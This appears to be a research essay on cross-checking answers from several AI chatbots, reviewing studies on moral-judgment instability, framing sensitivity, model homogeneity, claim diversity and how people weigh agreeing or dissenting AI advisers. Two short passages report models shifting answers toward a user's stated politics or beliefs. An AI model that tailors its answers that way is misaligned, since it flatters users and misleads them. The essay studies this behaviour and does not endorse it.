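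Repeating the question separates the two. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used this method on personal disputes from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged each unchanged story three times, and each model's most common verdict on a story became its reference. The researchers then altered the presentation, for example by adding a line in which the narrator expresses self-doubt, and counted how often the verdict changed. They also distinguished changes that moved blame on to or off the narrator from smaller ones, such as a change from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is".

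Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement using one score per model for each request, so chance probably explains some of the 70,000 divergent cases. Chance is less likely to explain the companies' typical priorities, because random variation would mostly average out over so many requests.

### Differences that come from the wording

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), an audit released in January, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, including one about a hospital that could override a patient's refusal of treatment. The test's basic pair of statements differed only in whether the people involved should or should not take the action. Each model responded to each version 30 times, either agreeing or disagreeing. A model that agrees with "should" ought to disagree with "should not", so the researchers reversed the answers to the negative version before comparing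 the two.

Agreement between models fell from 73 per cent on the positive version to 59 per cent on the negative one, although the dilemmas and the models were the same. Asking only the negative version would have made the models' ethics seem considerably more different than asking only the positive one.

The four smallest models, with one to four billion weights, mostly disagreed with whatever statement they were given. They disagreed 76 per cent of the time when it said the action "should" be taken and 77 per cent when it said "should not". The researchers' measure counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the action, so these models appeared to endorse it 24 per cent of the time under the first wording and 77 per cent under the second. The commercial models were generally steadier, though several still shifted considerably with the wording.

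Elkins and Chun point out that someone who thinks the hospital may override the refusal but doesn't have to can consistently reject both statements. Human coders found only one such judgement among 198 responses, so this explains very little of the shift. They also found that forcing every response into "agree" or "disagree" overcounted endorsements by 38 per cent, because it hid hedged answers and refusals to take a side. In 13 per cent of the responses, the reasoning contradicted the stated decision. The instability is therefore smaller than the raw percentages imply, but the coders confirmed that it exists.

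Removing the randomness from the models' output did not reduce the effect of the framing, so repeating the question would not have averaged it out. But a version of Grok 4.1 that reasoned before answering was 57 per cent less sensitive to the framing than the version that didn't.

More ordinary changes of wording can also reverse an answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed a model's position in 16.9 per cent of pairs for openly available models and 4.2 per cent for closed commercial ones.

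Even when a cross-check gives every model the same question, the wording can affect their answers differently if some models are more sensitive to it than others. A loaded term could shift an open model's answer and leave a commercial model's unchanged, and the user would then see a disagreement that a more neutral question might not have produced. If the term shifted both answers the same way, the user would see agreement instead.

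Information about the user can also change a model's answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that describing the user as liberal or conservative moved the models' answers towards the user's side. Chatbots with memory may have stored different information about the same person, so a regular ChatGPT user who asks Claude for a second opinion may be comparing a personalised answer with an impersonal one. Turning off memory, or leaving personal details out of both conversations, removes that difference.

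A framing difference can reasonably be attributed to the models if it is clearly larger than the variation between one model's repeated answers and remains when the question is reworded. The official could ask each model three times in new conversations, then reword the question to ask whether the high street should stay open to cars. If Model C brings up the pharmacy every time and the others never do, the difference probably comes from the models.

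### How different are the framings?

A real difference can still be small. Researchers often measure how alike two texts are by converting each into an embedding, a long list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two lists, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' responses to requests with no single right answer, selected from real conversations with chatbots. Average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the pair. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and Jiang and colleagues reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They warned that exposure to such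 uniform text could make human thought more uniform. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School.

A similarity of 80 per cent is high only if two responses with different ideas would score lower. It does not mean that the responses share 80 per cent of their ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, a vocabulary and a format, which all raise the score.

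Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (September 2026) used a harder comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Working mostly with the original responses, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another to a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a model label each response's main idea. The pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8, the threshold for treating responses as near-repetitions.

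This accounts for much of the original effect but not all of it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2 per cent of response pairs scored above 0.8, which is 1.9 times the rate for different ideas under the first method and 3.1 times the rate under the second. Models therefore appear to repeat ideas more than the request alone would explain.

Schaeffer and colleagues then had a model read the metaphors and record what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new responses from 15 more recent models, so three responses picked at random would all contain it about half the time. In the original data, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent of responses and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the metaphors still varied little, with one dominant image and a scattering of rare ones. Time was among the least varied of the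 twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how little the responses vary.

Nobody has yet compared the models with people on the same requests, so the evidence can show that models repeat one another but not that they do so more than people would. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of human writers might also have used that metaphor most often. Schaeffer and colleagues started a small collection of human responses but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that AI models had written most of them.

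In a revised version published on 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the weaver as a secondary cluster. They are also more cautious about the baseline and about their original claim that the remedy must come from changes in training. They still report a pronounced hivemind effect, but leave open whether the cause is the training text, later training or something else.

Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the claim about training with an experiment. When they rewrote the request to address the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the responses they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise, so the instructions apparently moved models away from the most common idea without leading them to many new ones.

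The dispute concerns creative requests more than decisions, and the similarity score it mainly relies on would work poorly for the high street question. An answer about collisions and an answer about the pharmacy would discuss the same street, council and cars in the same helpful tone, so they might well score above 0.7. The sentence about residents who can't reach the pharmacy would barely affect the score, though it might change the decision. Two long answers can therefore score as highly similar even when their framing differs in an important way.

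The hivemind evidence is compatible with the differences that Zhang and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues looked for requests that would make models respond differently, while Jiang and colleagues used requests as users had written them. Models may well draw on similar considerations but rank them differently when two conflict, much as the four models did with healthcare.

### The range of claims

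If models do share a stock of considerations, its size matters, because a panel of models can only disagree about the importance of considerations that at least one of them mentions. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured something close to this in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025, published at the EMNLP conference in 2026). They gave 27 models, including GPT-5 and several generations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. A program split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

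The researchers then calculated each model's diversity on a topic from the share p of claims that fell in each group:

diversity = exp(−Σ p × ln p)

This is the exponential of the entropy used earlier to measure disagreement. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If it makes one of them 85 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each, its diversity is only 1.8, because it mostly repeats one claim.

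Every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The web pages had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Search was therefore 18.7 per cent more diverse than GPT-5, and Wright and colleagues consider this a minimum. Equivalently, GPT-5 was 15.7 per cent less diverse than search, not at least 18.7 per cent less, as Digital Trends reported.

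Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones of similar size, except in the Qwen family, and the latest Gemma and GPT models improved most. Giving models passages from search results to answer from, known as retrieval, raised the diversity of their claims by about 70 per cent on average. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known points. Smaller models may also make more mistakes, which would raise their diversity scores because the measure counts false claims as well as true ones.

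The same caveat applies to the web pages, some of which were probably wrong. Forty human authors also vary their phrasing more than one model does, so a program that sometimes fails to recognise a paraphrase could overstate the web's advantage. The result describes what a whole population of users would encounter, since nobody reads 40 pages or sends 200 versions of a request. A single person who reads one page may get a narrower view than one who reads a chatbot's summary.

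For someone who consults a panel, the main limitation is that Wright and colleagues measured each model separately. Three models together could offer a wider range of claims than any one of them, and perhaps match the search results, but adding models would widen the range very little if they mostly repeat the same claims. The hivemind evidence makes some repetition likely, but it can't show how much to expect on factual topics.

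For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the eight countries, the models' English answers reflected the English article significantly more than the local one, and they didn't reflect the local article significantly more for any country. Several models asked in English about an event in one of those countries might therefore agree on how to frame it because they all left out the same local account.

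## What do people do when several AI advisers agree or disagree?

A panel of AI advisers can be more accurate than any of its members and still leave its user worse off, because the user decides which answer to follow. Users may follow AI advice that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject AI advice that is right (under-reliance). In experiments, extra advisers have often reduced one of these mistakes while increasing the other.

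### One, three or five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran experiments with 348 online workers, mostly in Asia. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether somebody at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They read a short profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence. They then read each AI adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and made a final prediction. For 260 participants, the panel had one, three or five AI advisers. The other 88 took part in a follow-up described below.

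The advisers were decision trees, not chatbots. A decision tree is a small program that makes a prediction by applying a series of simple tests to the profile. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70 per cent. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three details that had influenced it most.

Before reading any advice, people were right 64 per cent of the time. In the income task, their final accuracy was 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. In the dating task, median accuracy was 64 per cent with one adviser and 68 per cent with three. The number of advisers made no detectable difference to predictions about reoffending, and people did not do significantly better with five advisers than with one on any task. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

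Even the successful panels look less impressive when compared with how well the advisers did alone. In the dating task, the median person with three advisers did slightly worse than someone would have by copying any one adviser without reading the profile.

The panel's size mattered less than whether its members agreed. These are the results for panels of three, in cases where a person's first answer differed from the majority's:

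| Task | Switched to a right majority: unanimous panel | Switched to a right majority: one dissenter | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people who started with the right answer nearly always gave it up when all three advisers were wrong. They were almost three times as likely to keep it when one adviser dissented. But dissent also made people about half as likely to correct their own mistakes, so it reduced over-reliance on the advisers and increased under-reliance.

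Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often the majority is right when it contradicts the person. At the income task's rates, if the majority is right in 80 out of 100 such cases, people get about 76 right answers when the panel is unanimous and 49 when one adviser dissents. If the majority is right in only 20, they get about 35 with a unanimous panel and 57 with a dissenter. Both panels lead to the same number of right answers when the majority is right a little less than half the time. A visible dissenter is therefore most useful to someone who knows the subject better than the panel does.

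Some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, whether the advisers disagreed depended on the profiles. A profile on which three programs agree may contain an obvious clue, such as a doctorate, that also makes their explanations more convincing. A cleaner test would show everyone the same profile and include a dissenting adviser for only half of the participants.

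With five advisers, people improved on their first answers in all three tasks when the advisers split four to one, but in none when they split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and hesitation, and some participants complained that conflicting advice confused them. But if the advisers' errors were independent, a three-to-two majority would be no more reliable than a single adviser, like the two-to-one majority discussed earlier. When it contradicted a person who is right 64 per cent of the time, it would be right in about 57 per cent of cases, so even someone who weighed the advice perfectly would gain little. A four-to-one majority would be right in about 88 per cent of such conflicts. People's responses roughly matched this difference. In the income task, they switched to the majority's answer 74 per cent of the time when the split was four to one and 30 per cent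 when it was three to two.

In all three tasks, people also became more confident after unanimous advice from three advisers and less confident after a split. In panels of five, a single dissenter did not significantly lower confidence, but a three-to-two split lowered it in two of the three tasks.

### A second opinion on every question

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied a simpler situation, in which a person has one main AI adviser and gets a second opinion on its advice. American online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All saw the same AI model's verdicts, which were right on 15 of the 20. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another worker's real verdict on every review, taken from an earlier round. The researchers chose workers who had agreed with the AI often (77 per cent of the time), about half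 the time, or seldom (30 per cent).

All three kinds of second opinion made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. With the workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The fall looks bigger, but the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews:

change in accuracy = 0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 points

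Accuracy did not change significantly in this experiment. By the same arithmetic, a second opinion with these effects would help only if the AI was wrong on more than a third of the questions. Lu and colleagues say that, in general, routine second opinions are more likely to help when the main adviser is poor and to do harm when it is good.

Many of the second opinions were also wrong. The published agreement rates imply that workers who usually agreed with the AI were right on 72 per cent of the reviews, while those who seldom agreed were right on only 42 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. When these workers contradicted the AI, it was still right 74 per cent of the time, almost exactly its usual rate. Their disagreement was therefore practically useless for spotting the AI's mistakes, but people who saw it moved furthest away from the AI's advice. Lu and colleagues suspect that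 participants used disagreement as a rough sign of the AI's overall quality instead of working out who was right about each review.

The participants may have known little about each review beyond the verdicts shown beside it. Each review was 280 to 300 words long, but the median person finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, less than nine seconds per review. That is too fast to read the reviews, so most people must have glanced at the text and relied heavily on the verdicts. Someone who reads both sides of a disagreement carefully could well do better.

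In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, trained with a different algorithm. It actually came from the same set of workers' answers, and the new label made no detectable difference. Under-reliance rose in all four conditions with second opinions, and over-reliance fell in three of them. This time, accuracy was significantly lower than without a second opinion in two of the four. So people reacted to a supposed second AI much as they did to a person, but the experiment can't show how they would react to a real one, which would make mistakes on different reviews than the workers did.

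### Asking for a second opinion only when in doubt

The third experiment, with 336 people, showed the second opinion only when someone pressed a button. If people can sense when the AI is wrong, they should press the button mostly on those reviews and avoid being misled on the others.

People could sense only slightly, if at all, when the AI was wrong. Only about a third of those who had a button for requesting a second opinion ever pressed it. Among the people who pressed it, those whose second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI asked for one on 51 per cent of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right. The gap was similar for people whose second opinions came from the other workers, and even with both groups combined it could be chance. Across everyone who had the button, including those who never used it, under-reliance on the AI still rose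 and over-reliance did not fall significantly.

The result looks better for the 31 people who asked at least once and got the better second opinions. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no button, using age, education, programming knowledge and a short test of reflective thinking, among other things. The people who asked followed wrong advice 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for their matches, but that difference could be due to chance. The people who chose to press the button may also have already doubted the AI more, and the matching could not remove that difference. Among the 44 people who asked and got the worse second opinions, both effects from the earlier experiments appeared again.

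Weak evidence supports asking a second model only when the first answer seems doubtful. But people who do this won't ask a second model about wrong answers that look right.

### Evidence, pressure and overload

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a majority. In informational conformity, a person takes the majority's agreement as evidence that the majority is right. In normative conformity, a person follows the majority to fit in or to avoid the discomfort of standing alone. A third possible reason is overload, when a person has too many answers to compare and falls back on a shortcut such as counting them.

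*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of the number of AI agents alone. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents drew on the same script of arguments in every condition. A single agent made all the points, while several agents took turns making them, so larger groups added no new arguments.

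Three agents that disagreed with a participant moved that person's opinion about half a point towards their side on a six-point scale. A single agent making the same points moved opinions slightly away from its side. In the terms used earlier, the three agents counted as exactly one judge, but people gave them more weight than that. Participants also reported more pressure to agree when there were several agents.

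Five agents did not persuade people more than three did, and some participants moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with a participant, five made the person's view more extreme than three did, but neither group's effect differed significantly from that of a single agent. Three agents had a clearly different effect from one on only one of the two topics. With about 30 people per group, these details may not replicate. The agents had cartoon faces, introduced themselves and talked in a group chat, which probably encouraged social feelings more than reading three answers in separate browser tabs would.

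Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign of pressure in their prediction tasks. On a scale from 0 to 6, average ratings of pressure from the AI stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 and did not rise significantly with the number of advisers. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups, which could be chance. In the follow-up, 88 people received advice from three advisers with photographs, names and a conversational tone. These human-like features changed neither people's accuracy nor how often they followed the advice.

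These results fit better with people treating agreement as evidence than with people wanting to belong. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", and another described changing an answer because they thought of it as a majority vote. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, whereas opinions about self-driving cars may leave more room for wanting to belong. But a few participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, so both motives were probably present.

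People can reasonably treat agreement as evidence, but they may give it too much weight when the advisers share errors. According to Sasahara and colleagues, experiments have shown that individuals and small groups often treat correlated signals as if they were independent. Someone who does this with three models will be too confident when the models agree.

In all four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were less sure of their first answer were more easily persuaded. The experiments used only one adviser at a time, but people who consult several models are often unsure from the start, so they will probably find agreement among the models more convincing than a confident person would.

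Large panels create the opposite danger, because some dissent is normal even when the majority is right. A person who takes every division as a sign that the panel has failed would reject many correct majorities. Sasahara and colleagues calculated the panel size at which a split with at least two advisers on each side becomes as likely as a correct majority. If the advisers are independent and each right 60 per cent of the time, that size is six. At 70 per cent accuracy it is fourteen, and at 80 per cent or more such splits are always less likely than a correct majority, however large the panel. These are predictions from a mathematical model, and the researchers leave it to others to test how people respond.

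### Reading two answers, or three

Unlike the others, one 2024 experiment measured how well people understood what they had read. Its 252 participants in the United States and Britain read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. All participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

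When the passages all agreed, people almost always followed them. Of the 57 participants whose first answer had been different, 54 switched to the AI's, including 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer and then read only wrong passages. When one of three passages dissented, 5 of 16 people kept their right answer against a wrong majority. As in the income task, dissent also had a drawback, since 11 of 38 people who saw one dissenting passage did not adopt a right majority's answer.

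Contradictory passages lowered people's opinion of the AI. Raw comprehension scores were about the same, but the contradictory passages improved comprehension once the researchers adjusted for how many passages were correct and which came first. Several participants wrote that the contradiction had made them stop and think about the text.

This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. A reader with two contradictory answers has no majority to follow and has to examine them, but a third answer lets the reader count how many agree. One participant reported being confident in a wrong answer "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Overload could also explain the result, since three passages take longer to compare. If counting is the main problem, cross-checking two models may sometimes make a person think harder than cross-checking three, even though three would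 produce a majority more often.

The experiment used a single question and only 18 people for each arrangement of passages. Participants were also told that every passage came from the same AI assistant, which makes the experiment closer to resampling one model than to cross-checking several. People have good reason to trust an assistant less when it contradicts itself, but if two companies' models contradict each other, the reader may well conclude that only one of them is unreliable.

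### Experiments with newer models, and the missing test of framing

For advisers, the experiments above used decision trees, other workers' answers under a new label, scripted agents running on GPT-4, and passages written by GPT-3.5, not the leading chatbots of 2026. People now have more experience with AI and usually get longer, better-argued answers, so the percentages may have changed. But any cue that makes people follow a panel less will still help when the panel is wrong and hurt when it is right.

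In all the experiments on accuracy, the advisers also disagreed about which answer was correct, such as "positive" or "negative", or "Germany" or "the United Kingdom". I found no experiment that gave people several AI answers that framed a decision differently, as the three models did with the high street, and then measured whether those people made better decisions.

The closest study is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026), which separated an adviser's recommendation from its reasons. In the study, 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. If a participant's answers showed that caring for others mattered more to them than achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there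 shows care. Another recommended the party because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The last recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

For each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision:

| Recommendation | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| The option the person's values favour | The person's own priority | 31% |
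| The option the person's values favour | The competing value | 29% |
| The other option | The person's own priority | 40% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice may like an alternative recommendation that starts from values they share. This would be encouraging for cross-checks because it suggests that people do not simply choose the model that confirms what they already think.

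The table allows a less interesting explanation. Two advisers recommended the favoured option and so had to share its supporters, while the adviser recommending the other option had no competition. If 60 per cent of choices went to the favoured option and people ignored the advisers' reasons, the shares would be 30, 30 and 40 per cent, which is almost exactly what happened. When two advisers made the same recommendation, the one with the person's own priorities had no detectable advantage. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked people what they would do. Somebody who values friendship may still have wanted to stay at home, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with them actually agreed.

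The preference for the contrary adviser also faded when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advice first. People chose not to consult any AI adviser in 12 per cent of those choices, and chose not to have one act for them in 38 per cent.

Even a clear preference for one adviser would not show that it improved anyone's decision, and people may like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their later donations did not differ from those of people who had talked to a human adviser or to nobody.

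*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied how people describe things, which is closer to framing than a yes-or-no prediction is. People and AI agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds and arrived at a shared description. People were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they thought was an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large part of the group. A way of describing a problem may therefore spread more easily when several AI models use it, though the experiment didn't test whether the descriptions people adopted led to better decisions.

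## When does a disagreement about framing improve a judgement, and when does it mislead?

The experiments on AI panels mostly used questions with right answers, so the case for reading several framings rests on older research about how people make up their minds. It has three premises:

1. An answer with a single framing hides some of the options and values at stake.
2. A second framing makes the person notice that there was a choice.
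3. The person can then decide what matters most.

There is good evidence that framings hide things and fairly good evidence that a contrary view makes people think again, but much less evidence that they then decide well.

### What a single framing hides

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the disease expected to kill 600 people comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which also includes a test with a clearly better answer. They asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the gamble on the loss were chosen together by 73 per cent of people, while 3 per cent gambled on the gain and took the sure loss.

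Adding the two decisions together shows that the popular combination was a mistake:

| Combination | 25 per cent chance | 75 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, gamble on the loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 |
| Gamble on the gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 |

The unpopular combination is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose it. The first group had the same information but treated the decisions separately. A council could make a similar mistake by voting on the high street closure at one meeting and on disabled parking at the next.

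Comparing frames doesn't always show which one to trust. Someone whose choice between the disease programmes changes with the wording has inconsistent preferences, but they can't work out from the arithmetic which preference to give up. Tversky and Kahneman write that people are normally unaware of alternative frames, would want their preferences not to depend on the frame, and often don't know how to resolve the inconsistencies they notice. That supports the first two premises and casts some doubt on the third. They suggest asking "What will I feel then?" instead of "What do I want now?", which an official could adapt by asking what daily life on the high street would be like a year after the closure.

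### Considering the opposite

People can reduce some biases by looking for reasons why their current view might be wrong. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments in which people judged new evidence on social issues and tested impressions of someone's personality. Getting them to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

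The same strategy reduces anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to drift towards a number they have just considered. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested the strategy on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years' experience. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and others 5,000. Half of the experts listed arguments against his figure before giving an estimate, and the figure influenced them less than it influenced the rest. According to Mussweiler and colleagues, earlier studies had found that neither a prize for accuracy nor a warning about anchoring removed the effect.

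So an official who has read Model A's answer probably gains little by resolving to keep an open mind. Asking "Why might road safety be the wrong way to look at this?" is more promising, and Model C's answer already gives one reason. The car experts came up with reasons themselves, and reading one may help less. But Lord and colleagues also reduced bias with materials that simply made the opposite possibility more noticeable, which is closer to reading a second answer.

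The car had a market price, though, so moving estimates away from an arbitrary number was clearly an improvement. There is no comparable standard for checking a framing, so an official who considers the opposite of a good one may become less sure of it for no good reason.

### Does the dissenter have to mean it?

Anyone can get a second framing by telling Model A to argue the other side. Research on human groups gives some reason to prefer disagreement that nobody requested. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

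In the first experiment, people in groups of four, separated by partitions, used computers to discuss compensation for an injury. The researchers had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups the fourth member argued for a high award, presented either as a real opinion or as a devil's advocate role assigned by the experimenter. The arguments were identical, but participants who faced a real dissenter went on to list thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending their own position.

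In the second experiment, published in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people proposed solutions to a management problem after eight rounds of discussion. Real dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones, but a devil's advocate didn't, even when everyone knew that the advocate believed the position and would have argued it anyway.

It is hard to say which kind of dissenter an AI model resembles. When Model C brings up the pharmacy in reply to a neutral question, nobody has assigned it that role, so its answer partly resembles real dissent. But Nemeth attributes the benefit to the dissenter's conviction and courage, and a reader may not credit a chatbot with either. Since the arguments were the same in every condition, the effect depended on what participants believed about the person making them. People might treat all AI disagreement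 as role-play, and then a framing from a separate model would prompt no more thought than one produced on request.

Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and had no way to tell whether anyone reached a better verdict on the injury case.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) make a well-known mathematical argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulate solvers searching a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value for how good an answer it is. A solver is a list of three step lengths, such as 12, 4 and 5. It checks the point 12 ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4, then 5, and repeats this until none of its steps finds a higher value. In a group, the next solver continues from where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no solver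 can find a higher value.

Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with groups of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for the nine that did best alone, and the random group did better on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 landscapes. The best solvers were too similar. On one landscape, all nine had both 4 and 12 among their steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

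Hong and Page added a theorem with three main assumptions: every solver sometimes stops short of the best answer, some other solver can always make progress from that point, and one solver is better on average than any other. If these hold and the groups are large enough, a randomly drawn group will outperform an equally large group of the best individuals from a bigger pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson, 2014), using a die to illustrate the proof. Each face stands for one of six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best answer together. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of solver 1, and by assumption they get stuck wherever one copy does. The "diverse" group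 beats the "able" group because it contains every solver rather than fifty copies of one. Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions and has no bearing on whom to hire.

Thompson also found an error in the theorem, which needs the extra condition that no two points have the same value. If two points tie, solvers can pass the search back and forth between them without ever reaching the top. For the simulation, Thompson built groups with the greatest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than a typical random group. Thompson therefore attributes the random groups' success to randomness, which often improves search programs.

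Kuehn (2017) defends Hong and Page in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calling Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but values the point about randomness. Grim and colleagues have a better reply to that point. They found that groups chosen to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat random groups, so the benefit comes from coverage. But they also found that the best performers narrowly beat random groups when neighbouring points had similar values, so that skill at one problem carried over to the next. Random groups did better again when there were more step lengths to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

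Thompson seems right that the theorem proves very little. *Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Framework* (2023) later supported that criticism with simple versions that don't need probability. The idea of coverage still holds, and it fits the high street quite well. The three models proposed a full closure, a weekend closure and a closure with permits for disabled drivers. Three copies of Model A might have produced only the full closure.

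However, all of Hong and Page's solvers agree on which of two solutions is better. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that their "perspectives" are different ways of representing the possible solutions. The high street models also disagree about what makes a solution good, because one puts injuries first and another puts shop takings first. So the mathematics gives some support to using several framings to find options, but it doesn't support any way of choosing between those options.

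### When the question supplies the framing

Several models can share a framing because the user's wording suggested it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) measured this with questions from law, finance and medicine. In one, somebody wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts", but "consumer" is tempting. The neutral version of the question listed the options, while other versions named the right category or a wrong one.

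Nine openly available models chose correctly 55 to 62 per cent of the time on the neutral version. Accuracy averaged 70 to 90 per cent when the framing favoured the right option and 48 to 62 per cent when it favoured a wrong one. The effect was much larger when the question itself named a wrong option and gave no reason for it. The weakest model was then right only 27.5 per cent of the time and the strongest 61 per cent. When the question stayed neutral but included a reason pointing to a wrong option, accuracy was 67 to 85 per cent. That is higher than on the fully neutral version, which suggests that the versions weren't equally hard, since a misleading hint shouldn't raise accuracy.

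The models had between 3.8 and 70 billion weights and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models were more consistent when the framing favoured a wrong option, so the leading models of 2026 may well be harder to mislead. Still, if three models agree that the closure is "mainly a road safety issue", they may just be repeating the official's description.

An explicit instruction to take a side has a strong effect on commercial models too. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt stated a belief and ended with a yes-or-no question. In between, some asked the model to focus on evidence supporting or challenging the belief.

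Every request to support a belief was paired with a request to challenge it, so a model that ignored the instructions would still appear to obey half the time. The rates of apparent obedience ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Subtracting disobedient answers from obedient ones corrects for answers that matched the instruction by chance. By that estimate, the instruction determined about 19 per cent of Claude's answers and 70 per cent of Gemini's. Stating a belief without an instruction made much less difference, with the models agreeing with the user 47 to 57 per cent of the time.

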